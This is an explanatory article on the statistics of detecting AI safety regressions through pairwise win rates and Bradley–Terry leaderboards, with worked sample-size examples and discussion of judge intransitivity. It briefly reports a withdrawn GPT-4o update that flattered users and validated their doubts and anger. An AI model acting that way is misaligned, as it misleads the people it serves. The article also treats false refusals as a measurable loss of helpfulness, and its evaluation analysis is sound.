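# Can pairwise preference win rates detect safety regressions?

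## What a win rate measures and what counts as a safety regression

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one language model's answers to another's. Companies that build chatbots use it to check whether a new version of a model improves on the old one. Suppose a company runs 10,000 requests through both versions, and the new version wins 52% of the comparisons. The old version gave dangerous advice in 10 of its answers, such as telling someone to combine two medicines that are lethal together, and the new version did so in 20. A team that looks only at the win rate will see a modest improvement and release the new version, even though it gave dangerous advice twice as often.

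### How a comparison works

A win rate is calculated from pairwise preferences, which are judgments that one of two answers to the same prompt (the text a user types) is better, or that they tie. The best-known site for collecting them is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and now belongs to a company called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting to find out which model is better, and then votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the official ranking.

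Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers rather than grade each one because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Later evidence supports that choice, since voters became harder to please but still preferred the same models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

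A developer who tracks complaints may mistake a pickier public for a worse model. Comparing the new version side by side with the old one largely avoids that mistake, but a relative vote doesn't show whether the winning answer was acceptable. One of two dangerous answers can still win, and if a tally treats "both are bad" as a tie, two dangerous answers count the same as two excellent ones.

Arena's judges are volunteers, while other evaluations hire crowd workers through online marketplaces or pay experts. By January 2024, about 90,000 Arena volunteers had cast some 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena voters agreed well with experts about which answer was better overall, but they might not agree as well about which was more dangerous.

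The judge is increasingly a language model, which needs only a short prompt to compare two answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) gave such a judge two answers to a question, warned it that either might be wrong, and asked which one it was more confident answered the question correctly, with no option to tie. They collected about 100,000 comparisons this way for one set of 1,318 school mathematics problems. Their instruction asked about accuracy because that was what they were studying. A developer who uses a similar instruction to compare two versions of a medical chatbot has not asked the judge to consider whether the answers are dangerous.

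### From votes to a score

The simplest summary is the win rate, with a tie counted as half a win. If a new version wins 430 comparisons out of 1,000, loses 390 and ties 180, its win rate is (430 + 90)/1,000, or 52%. A win rate depends on the opponent and the set of prompts. The same model might win 52% against its predecessor and 30% against a competitor's best model. When a developer uses the same opponent throughout, that opponent is called the baseline.

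A leaderboard has a harder job, because it must put dozens of models in one list when some pairs have hardly met. Arena and many others use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each model i a single strength, θi, and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − θj))).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and as the gap in strength grows, the stronger model's chance of winning approaches 100%. The predictions depend only on differences in strength, so adding 5 to every strength changes none of them. Chiang and colleagues therefore set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena also reweights the votes so that pairs the site shows often do not dominate the result. The formula assumes that one number per model is enough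 to predict every match-up.

Leaderboards usually print these strengths as Elo points, a scale from competitive chess. The conversion is a change of units: multiply θ by 400/ln 10, which is about 173.7, and add a constant to give the numbers a familiar size. If R is the score in Elo points, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Ri − Rj)/400)),

so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

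| Lead in Elo points | Difference in θ | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 14 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 35 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 91% |

The new version in the opening example would therefore stand about 14 points above the old one.

Elo is also the name of a method for calculating chess ratings. It adjusts a rating after each game, in sequence, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once. Arena used the Elo method at first, then switched to Bradley–Terry but kept the chess-like scale. Chiang and colleagues explain that Arena switched because Bradley–Terry strengths are better for statistical estimation.

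### Where developers use these numbers

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Arena had more than three million votes in total. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

Arena can influence which models companies release. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer may test an unreleased model on the site under an anonymous label, and may test several variants this way. The site normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each, reports the results privately to the developer and takes the model down. A developer can therefore test five candidates and release the one voters like best. Arena, then called LMArena, told its voters that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which models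 they release. Arena sells evaluations, so it has an interest in making this claim, but its policy shows how votes can affect a developer's choice of model.

Companies also run comparisons on their own users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided on releases at the time. A candidate model first went through fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talked to it. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. If the candidate still looked promising, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI published the account after withdrawing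 a GPT-4o update that had looked good in the A/B test but flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

In a process like this, developers rely on dedicated tests, rather than user preferences, to catch a model that explains how to build a weapon. Where no dedicated test exists, win rates matter more because they may be the only quantitative evidence about the new version's behaviour. They can then end up serving as a safety check even though nobody designed them for that purpose.

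### What counts as a safety regression

A safety regression is an increase, from one model version to the next, in how often or how severely the model's outputs cause harm. To find one, a developer has to examine both, as well as who is harmed.

Frequency is the simplest of these to measure, but it still depends on what one counts. The harm rate, written p, is the share of a model's outputs, on a stated set of prompts, that are harmful. In December 2026 Arena published its first safety ranking of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), which counted harmful behaviour directly instead of asking for votes. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 models with openly available weights, inside an isolated test environment. Other models graded the results.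 On average, the models went along with the request in about 15% of runs, but they went along with 28.8% of requests at least once in five attempts. For the most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2% of runs and 68.3% of requests. Either count is valid, but a developer who counted runs for the old version of a model and requests for the new one could find a regression that never happened.

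The choice of prompts matters at least as much, because the same behaviour can look common on one set of prompts and rare on another. Arena picked those 735 requests because a model should refuse them, but most conversations contain no such request. In Arena's early traffic, an automatic filter flagged about 3% of user requests as unsafe. If a model complied with 15% of such requests and did no harm elsewhere, its harm rate over all traffic would be 0.45%, or about one answer in 220. This is only a rough estimate, since the 3% and 15% figures come from different years and different kinds of task.

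Harmful answers can become less frequent but more severe. An old version might give 20 bad answers in 10,000, each recommending a somewhat excessive dose of a vitamin, while a new version gives 5, each recommending a fatal dose of a painkiller. The harm rate has fallen by three quarters, but few people would call the new version safer. One could multiply the rate of each kind of harm by a severity weight and add up the results, Σ pk·sk, where pk is the rate of harm of kind k and sk is its weight. But someone has to choose the weights, and people will reasonably disagree about how much worse a death is than an upset stomach.

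An average over all users can hide a regression that affects only a few of them. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users are adults, for whom the harm rate drops from 10 to 8 per 10,000 answers, and the other 5% are teenagers, for whom it rises from 10 to 30. The overall rate falls from 10 to 9.1, even though the rate for teenagers triples. Often the person at risk is not a user at all. The requests in Arena's safety ranking concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, where the victim is outside the conversation. Only the user votes, so a swindler who asks for a convincing letter and gets one has good reason to vote for that answer.

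Harmful answers also need to be distinguished from false refusals, in which the model declines a request that was safe to answer. A model that becomes more cautious in general will tend to produce fewer harmful answers and more false refusals, and anyone who counts only the harmful answers will mistake a less useful model for a safer one. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. Its safety index combines the rate at which a model refuses the harmful requests with the rate at which it answers the harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis points out that without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

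A rise in false refusals is normally a loss of helpfulness under the definition above, not a safety regression. But if a model refuses to tell a parent what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, the refusal may do harm and should also count as a harmful output. It is better for evaluators to decide how to count such cases before the test than after they have seen which version benefits.

### Size, direction and severity

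Whether a win rate can reveal a safety regression depends on three separate questions.

A safety regression may be too small to see in a win rate. In the opening example, the new version gave 10 more dangerous answers in 10,000, which is one comparison in a thousand. Every other difference between the versions, from better code to a warmer tone, also changes the win rate.

The judge's harm sensitivity, q, determines whether votes tend to favor the safer answer. It is the probability that the judge votes against the harmful answer when exactly one of the two is harmful. A judge who always rejects the harmful answer has a q of 1, and a judge who chooses without regard to harm has a q of one half. If q is below one half, the judge tends to prefer harmful answers, so a new version does better the more of them it gives. Collecting more votes would then only make the developer more confident of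 the wrong conclusion.

A win rate doesn't measure how bad a harm is. The model loses one comparison whether a voter rejects its answer because it is long-winded or because it would kill someone.

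## How far a rare harm can move a win rate

Suppose two versions of a model write equally good answers, except that some are harmful. The old version gives harmful answers at rate p_old and the new version at rate p_new. These two rates and the judge's harm sensitivity, q, determine exactly how far the win rate moves.

### The formula

We assume for now that the two versions fail independently, meaning that a harmful answer from one doesn't change the chance of a harmful answer from the other. Each comparison falls into one of four cases.

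| Which answer is harmful | Probability | New version's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p_old)(1 − p_new) | 1/2 |
| Both | p_old × p_new | 1/2 |
| Only the old version's | p_old(1 − p_new) | q |
| Only the new version's | p_new(1 − p_old) | 1 − q |

In the first two cases nothing separates the versions, so each wins half the time. In the third, the new version does better than an even chance by q − 1/2. In the fourth, it does worse by the same amount. Its win rate, W, is therefore

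W = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)[p_old(1 − p_new) − p_new(1 − p_old)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives p_old × p_new once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the two cancel:

W = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)(p_old − p_new).

The effect of harmful answers on the win rate depends only on the difference between the two versions' harm rates. Two versions that each give harmful answers 30% of the time will score 50% against each other, as will two versions that never give harmful answers.

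Even with a perfect judge, the win rate changes by only half as much as the harm rate. If its harmful answers had been harmless, the new version would have won half of those comparisons, so each harmful answer lowers its win count by 0.5 on average.

If q is 1/2, the last term is zero and the win rate stays at 50% however dangerous the new version becomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) makes a related point about automated judges that grade each version's answers separately. If the same judge grades the model before and after a change, its biases cancel out and the change still shows, unless it lies entirely in the judge's blind spots. A q of 1/2 is such a blind spot. If q is below 1/2, the last term changes sign and a safety regression raises the win rate.

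### From one harmful answer in a thousand to two

Take the harm rates from the opening example, where the old version gave dangerous advice in 0.1% of its answers and the new version in 0.2%. Give the developer a perfect judge, with q = 1, and leave out every other difference between the versions. Then

W = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.001 − 0.002) = 0.4995.

The harm rate has doubled, and the win rate has fallen from 50% to 49.95%. On a leaderboard, that is a drop of about 0.35 Elo points.

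To notice such a small drop, the developer needs enough comparisons to tell it apart from luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula for the number of test questions an evaluation needs. With one answer per question it comes to

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × variance / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the variance measures how much the result differs from one question to the next. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often the developer will tolerate a mistake. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, in either direction, and an 80% chance of catching a real change of size δ. That makes z₁ 1.960 and z₂ 0.842, and the square of their sum is 7.849 before rounding. A comparison that scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with the two about equally likely, has a variance of 1/4. The developer therefore needs

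n = 7.849 × 0.25 / 0.0005² ≈ 7.8 million comparisons.

That is more than twice the roughly three million votes that *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported for all of Arena's models together. A developer who tests only for a fall in the win rate still needs about 6.2 million. With 1,000 comparisons, the minimum that Arena normally collects on an unreleased model, even a perfect judge would reliably reveal a rise in the harm rate only if it were about nine percentage points or more.

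The alternative is to have someone read each version's answers and count the harmful ones. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculations, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new))]² / (p_old − p_new)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 0.1% and 0.2%, it comes to about 23,500 answers from each version. The win rate needs about 334 times as many.

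That ratio follows from the two formulas. When harm is rare, the counting formula is close to 7.849 × (p_old + p_new)/(p_old − p_new)². With a perfect judge, the win-rate formula is 7.849/(p_old − p_new)². Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(p_old + p_new) = 1/0.003, or 333. In 99.7% of these comparisons, neither answer is harmful. Someone counting harm records two zeros for each, but a judge who has to choose effectively picks at random, and the noise from millions of random picks obscures the few votes about harm.

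The gap in how much data the two methods need widens as the harm gets rarer. To detect a doubling from a rate p, a developer needs about 23.5/p answers from each version if they count harmful answers, and about 7.85/p² comparisons if they use the win rate. If the harm is ten times rarer, counting takes ten times as much data and the win rate takes a hundred times as much.

Developers do count harmful behavior at this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models attempted every task, a simulation of that size could reliably detect a halving of a flag rate as low as about 0.09% of tasks. The same number of pairwise votes, even from a perfect judge, would reliably detect only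 changes in the harm rate of at least 1.2 percentage points.

No real judge spots every harmful answer, and the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/(2q − 1)². For the same doubling of harm:

| Harm sensitivity q | New version's win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.95% | 7.8 million |
| 0.75 | 49.975% | 31 million |
| 0.6 | 49.99% | 196 million |
| 0.5 | 50% | no number is enough |
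| 0.4 | 50.01% | 196 million, to reach the wrong conclusion |

### Small improvements can hide the harm

A large enough company could perhaps collect 7.8 million comparisons, but it would still have a problem because successive versions of a model always differ in other ways too.

Let w be the new version's chance of winning when neither answer is harmful or both are. So far w has been 50%. If w rises to 50.05%, the overall win rate in the example returns to 50% and no longer shows that harm has doubled. That rise is about five extra wins in 10,000 comparisons, which a developer might get from slightly tidier formatting. Collecting more votes doesn't help, since it would only show more precisely that the two versions are level.

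In the opening example, the new version won 52% of the comparisons. With a perfect judge and no increase in harm, it would have won about 52.05%. The developer can't know this, because the only evidence about the new version's general quality is the same win rate.

### When the harm is concentrated in a few prompts

When the average harm rate is 0.1%, the risk on some prompts can be much higher. Most people ask a chatbot for things like recipes and help with spreadsheets, which are unlikely to lead to a dangerous answer. Suppose all the harm in the example comes from 0.5% of prompts, perhaps questions about combining medicines. On those prompts, the old version would give a harmful answer 20% of the time and the new version 40%. The overall rates would still be 0.1% and 0.2%.

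The developer now builds a targeted prompt set that contains only questions of this kind. With a perfect judge, the win rate is

W = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.4.

A win rate of 40% is about 70 Elo points below level, and the developer needs only about 200 comparisons to detect it. Counting is still cheaper, at about 80 answers from each version, but the gap has nearly closed. (The shortcut 1/(p_old + p_new) holds only for rare harm. Here the ratio is about 2.4.)

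The regression is the same as before, and only the prompts have changed. In ordinary traffic, 199 of every 200 comparisons have nothing to do with the harm, so the shift in the win rate is 200 times smaller. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor, so the developer needs 40,000 times as many. Small improvements are also less likely to offset the harm in a targeted set, because the new version would have to win about 68% of the comparisons in which the answers were equally harmful or harmless to get back to 50% overall.

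So whether a win rate can detect a rare harm depends largely on the prompts. Kaplan's experiments show the same dilution in another kind of score. Kaplan further trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the average score across seven kinds of behavior didn't move, although the models had clearly become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two traits and added a standard set of harmful requests. The models trained on harmful advice shifted towards self-interest and complied with more of the harmful requests. Kaplan notes that a single overall score would not have shown these changes.

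Harm in real products can be even more concentrated than in the example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. An update to GPT-5 raised the share of answers that met the company's standards from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. A perfect judge would give the new version a 57% win rate over the old one on those conversations, and about 400 comparisons would be enough to detect the difference.

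If the update had made the same difference to every message in that 0.05%, and to no others, the failure rate across all messages would have fallen by 0.007 percentage points. A developer would need about 1.6 billion comparisons on ordinary traffic to detect that change. The real number is probably higher, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

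The next table compares these cases and a hypothetical one from Kaplan, who asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. All figures assume a perfect judge and otherwise equal quality.

| Case | Harm or failure rate | New version's win rate | Comparisons needed | Answers to count, per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, all prompts | 0.1% to 0.2% | 49.95% | 7.8 million | 23,500 |
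| Kaplan's hypothetical case | 0.4% to 0.9% | 49.75% | 314,000 | 4,050 |
| OpenAI's difficult conversations | 23% to 9% | 57% | 400 | 107 |
| Running example, targeted set | 20% to 40% | 40% | 200 | 80 |

A developer can miss a regression concentrated in one topic even when every prompt in the test is about safety. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 97.84% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, against 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Almost the whole gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. If the judge were perfect and the two models' answers were otherwise equally good, Mythos Preview's win rate against Opus 4.6 would be about 49.3% on the full set of harmful requests, but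 at most 40% on those about drugs.

Mythos Preview also made an improvement that users would notice, refusing only 0.06% of harmless requests, against 0.71% for Opus 4.6. In a test with three of those harmless requests for every harmful one, and a judge who always votes against false refusals and harmful answers, Mythos Preview would win about 50.07% of the comparisons if the models were otherwise equal. Anthropic found the problem because it reported results for each category separately.

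A targeted set works only for harms that someone has thought to target. It also doesn't show how often the harm occurs in ordinary use, unless the developer knows what share of real prompts resemble those in the set. OpenAI built the main safety tests in its GPT-6 Astra report around requests that its existing models handled badly, and again warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The report also mentions a regression on hateful content in a test with images, but describes it as not statistically significant. That is less reassuring if the test contained few prompts, because a small test can easily miss a real regression.

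### Why a lethal answer costs only one vote

The formula has no term for severity, so a model loses one vote for a lethal instruction, the same as for a clumsy sentence. If a new version writes a slightly better sentence in 100 answers and a lethal instruction in 10 others, it wins by 90 votes.

When both answers are harmful, a judge can account for severity by voting for the less dangerous one. But if the two versions give harmful answers independently, at rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, both answers will be harmful in about two comparisons per million.

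In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues that giving up this information is often a fair trade because the scores that would preserve it are unreliable. In one public sample of 480 answers, a cheap automated judge gave 61% of them the same score, 0.85 out of 1. Its scores were more useful for ranking, since when it scored two answers differently, its ranking matched a stronger model's 73.6% of the time. Sood nonetheless concludes that pairwise wins are not enough on their own when a developer needs an absolute guarantee or a safety threshold.

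Counting harmful answers avoids part of this problem, because the grader only has to decide whether an answer is harmful, not whether it deserves 0.81 or 0.86. A count also prevents a hundred better sentences from offsetting ten lethal instructions. It treats all harms alike, though, so the developer must record severity separately.

In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, a paper presented at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) tested how pairwise rankings respond to rare, large errors. They compared Bradley–Terry rankings with what they call global scores, which grade each model against known correct answers. In one experiment, six models had rewritten 488 English texts to reverse their emotional tone. Levtsov and Ustalov attached long random strings to a random 5% of the outputs and ranked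 the models again.

The damaged models fell to near the bottom when the researchers ranked them by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn an output into the reference text. The Bradley–Terry rankings hardly moved. The formula above helps explain why. A model that loses every comparison in which its output is damaged, and is otherwise level with an undamaged copy of itself, still has a win rate of 47.5%. That is a deficit of only 17 Elo points, too small to drop it below any model that wasn't already close. Making the random strings ten times longer would increase the edit distance, but the model wouldn't lose any more votes.

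In a second experiment, Levtsov and Ustalov took nine models that detect toxic comments and made damaged copies that were completely confident whenever they were wrong. They then scored each measure on how well it separated the originals from the copies, where 1 means that every original ranked above every copy. A measure based on the average size of the errors scored 0.86, while the Bradley–Terry ranking scored between 0.59 and 0.66.

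Levtsov and Ustalov present this mostly as an advantage of pairwise comparison. They argue that a global score underrates a good model that occasionally fails badly, while a pairwise ranking can still identify it. That makes sense if the failure is a garbled paragraph that the user can ignore, but overlooking a fatal dose is dangerous because the developer needs to know about it. Levtsov and Ustalov also acknowledge that pairwise comparisons are "relatively insensitive to rare but large deviations" and recommend using several measures.

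The experiments involved no harmful advice and no human voters, so they don't measure how well people spot danger. In the rewriting experiment, the ranking also stayed largely stable under chrF, a global score that measures overlapping strings of characters on a fixed scale, where one ruined output can lower the average only so far. Any measure that limits how much one bad answer can lower the overall score will tend to have the same weakness as pairwise voting.

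### Ties, shared failures and grading errors

The estimate of 7.8 million comparisons assumes that the judge always picks a winner. Allowing ties reduces the noise without changing the expected win rate, as long as each tie counts as half a win. If a judge declares a tie in 90% of the comparisons where the answers are equally harmful or harmless, and never when only one is harmful, the developer needs about 800,000 comparisons.

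In the extreme case, a judge picks a winner only when exactly one answer is harmful and calls every other comparison a tie. The developer then needs about 23,500 comparisons, the same as for counting harmful answers directly. A win rate can therefore be as efficient as a direct count, but only if the judge ignores everything except harm, and then the win rate no longer measures which model people prefer.

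Ties may be common between successive versions, which often give similar answers. In Sood's tiny samples, the automated judge gave equal scores in 12 of 14 comparisons between a model and a near-copy of it, but in only 2 of 20 against a deliberately unhelpful model. Even at the near-copy's tie rate, the developer in the running example would need about 1.1 million comparisons. Levtsov and Ustalov found that a Bradley–Terry ranking needed more comparisons to stabilize when many ended in ties. Ties reduce the noise in each comparison, but they also leave fewer votes to distinguish nearly equal models.

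Two versions of the same model are also likely to fail on the same prompts, but this doesn't affect the win-rate formula. If more of the harmful answers come in pairs, the share of comparisons where only the old version's answer is harmful and the share where only the new version's is harmful fall by the same amount. The first share minus the second is still p_old − p_new. The concentrated example already has shared failures, because both versions give harmful answers only on the same 0.5% of prompts. Across all traffic, both answers are harmful in 400 comparisons per million, rather than 2, but the win rate is still 49.95%.

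Shared failures reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a regression by counting harmful answers, provided that the developer gives both versions the same prompts and analyzes the results in pairs. Miller shows that the variance of the difference between two models shrinks as their results become more correlated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing results and averaging over repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller at the same level of confidence. In the concentrated example, a paired count on ordinary traffic needs about 17,000 prompts instead of 23,500. Shared failures barely help the win rate, since nearly all its noise comes from comparisons in which neither answer is harmful.

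A thousand related prompts, such as several rewordings of each question, carry less information than a thousand unrelated ones. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was three times what the usual formula gave. If the developer's prompts were related to the same degree, the required sample would be nine times as large, whether the developer counts harmful answers or collects votes.

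Counting harmful answers also depends on an accurate grader, and harm can be hard to recognize. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge answers in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. If a grader catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, the flagged share in the running example rises from about 1.1% in the old version to 1.2% in the new one, and most of the flags are wrong. The developer then needs about 182,000 answers from each version instead of 23,500. A perfect pairwise judge would still need about 43 times as many comparisons.

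## Bradley–Terry scores and preferences that run in circles

A developer with only two versions of a model can compare them directly. To compare a dozen versions and several competitors' models, developers usually fit Bradley–Terry scores. Under these scores, the odds of A beating B and of B beating C determine the odds of A beating C, even if A and C were never compared directly. Such predictions depend on five assumptions, and a safety regression can undermine any of them.

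### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model gives each version a single score that combines helpfulness, tone and safety. If safety falls while helpfulness rises, the score may rise, fall or stay the same, and nobody can recover the two separate changes from it.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the one-number assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails worst between versions of the same model. The gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of winning) between versions was 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, so the better version wins about 57% of the time where the scores predict 55%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 suggested the same pattern but was inconclusive for versions alone.

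They explain that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Those details may have nothing to do with harm, and the effect was stronger for models with similar wording and formatting. A developer who compares two near-copies by subtracting their leaderboard scores gets the wrong odds, but a head-to-head test avoids this problem because it measures the win rate directly.

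Because the scores lie on a single line, they also imply that preferences are transitive. If voters favor A over B and B over C, they must favor A over C. A safety regression can break this rule when it comes with improvements elsewhere.

The fit assumes that votes are independent, but harmful answers tend to cluster. A version that mishandles one question about mixing medicines will probably mishandle others like it, so the usual margin of error is too small, as it is for any set of related prompts. In the 2024 Arena data, Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times as much variation as they would expect if the votes were independent and followed the model, which would make the true margins about 1.3 times as wide. Clustering is only one possible reason for the extra variation.

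Each score is also an average over a particular mix of prompts and voters. If a version gets worse at answering questions about self-harm and voters notice, its score will fall when such questions are common and recover when they become rare, even though the model hasn't changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, and warned that such removals can violate the Bradley–Terry assumptions. A retired version and its replacement may never have answered the same prompts.

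Finally, harmful answers violate the logistic curve's assumption that a weakness lowers a model's score by the same number of points against every opponent. Suppose a model answers 2% of prompts harmfully, its opponents never do, and the judge always rejects the harmful answer. Against an equal opponent, the model's win rate drops from 50% to 49%, a loss of 7 Elo points. Against a very weak opponent that it would otherwise beat 99% of the time, its win rate drops to 97%, a loss of about 190 points. No single score fits both results, so the model's place on the leaderboard depends partly on which opponents it faced.

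### Three releases, each better than the last

Imagine three releases of a chatbot, rated from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on three qualities.

| Version | Helpfulness | Style | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| v2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| v3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A judge prefers whichever version is better on two of three criteria (helpfulness, style and safety). Here v2 beats v1 on helpfulness and style, and v3 beats v2 on helpfulness and safety. Each release beats its predecessor, yet v3 loses to v1, which has better style and safety.

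Now suppose that the winner of each match takes 60% of the votes instead of all of them. That puts v2 about 70 Elo points above v1, and v3 about 70 above v2. If nobody runs v3 against v1, the Bradley–Terry scores put v3 140 points ahead and predict that it would win 69% of the comparisons, when it would actually win 40%. If somebody runs the missing match with as many votes as the others, the fit gives all three versions the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the winner of each match takes 60%.

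Many developers test each release only against the previous one. The company in this example could release v1 again under the name v4 and truthfully announce that it beats v3. After a series of such tests, the latest release can even be worse than the first on every quality. Suppose four releases are rated out of ten on the same three qualities, and score (8, 8, 8), (9, 9, 1), (10, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3). Each new release beats the previous one on two of the three qualities, but the last scores five points lower than the first on all three.

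Keeping an old release in the test would expose that decline, but it wouldn't have helped with the step from v1 to v2, where safety fell from 3 to 1 and v2 still won. Any ranking of just those two would correctly put v2 first, because judges preferred it. Circles distort rankings only when there are at least three models, so a test of two versions can miss a safety regression even though no circle is possible.

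The example depends on a judge who counts qualities and ignores the size of each difference. A judge who added up the ratings would never have circular preferences. In the four-release example, the totals are 24, 19, 14 and 9, so that judge would have objected to every release. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges have circular preferences.

### How often automated judges go in circles

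The most detailed study is *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025). It used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which an automated judge normally compares each model with one fixed baseline. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they compared 20 models that also appeared on Chatbot Arena.

The judge saw each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged the results into a preference between 0 and 1, and treated anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. They took models three at a time and counted the instructions on which the three results fitted no consistent ranking. These include full circles and cases such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. The next table gives the share of such instructions, first with the tie band and then with any margin, however narrow, counted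 as a win.

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the intransitivity therefore involves ties, and full circles are rare. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, intransitivity was most common when all three models were close in quality, as successive versions usually are.

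Xu and colleagues also measured milder departures from transitivity by comparing each pair's preference with the one implied by the other two pairs. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Much of the intransitivity came from position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one comparison in which swapping the answers changed the verdict. Averaging the two orders turned many of those verdicts into ties. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders produced 17% to 44% less intransitivity than showing the answers in a random order.

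Xu and colleagues argue that position bias causes only some of the intransitivity, because some remained where the order of the responses made no difference. Their counts suggest that this remainder is small. When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three closely matched models, it gave inconsistent results on 68 instructions, and in 67 of them at least one verdict depended on the order.

Giving the judge a checklist of things to look for reduced the number of intransitive cases only from 68 to 64. Asking it to reason step by step before choosing made its verdicts depend less on order but raised the number of intransitive cases to 153. A developer therefore can't assume that asking a judge to reason first will make it rank versions more consistently.

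The choice of baseline also changed the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. An average of 61% kept the same rank between any two lists. Some of this movement may be chance, since closely matched models swap places easily. The overall win rates contained no full circle when the researchers averaged both orders. One appeared only when they used a single judgment in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

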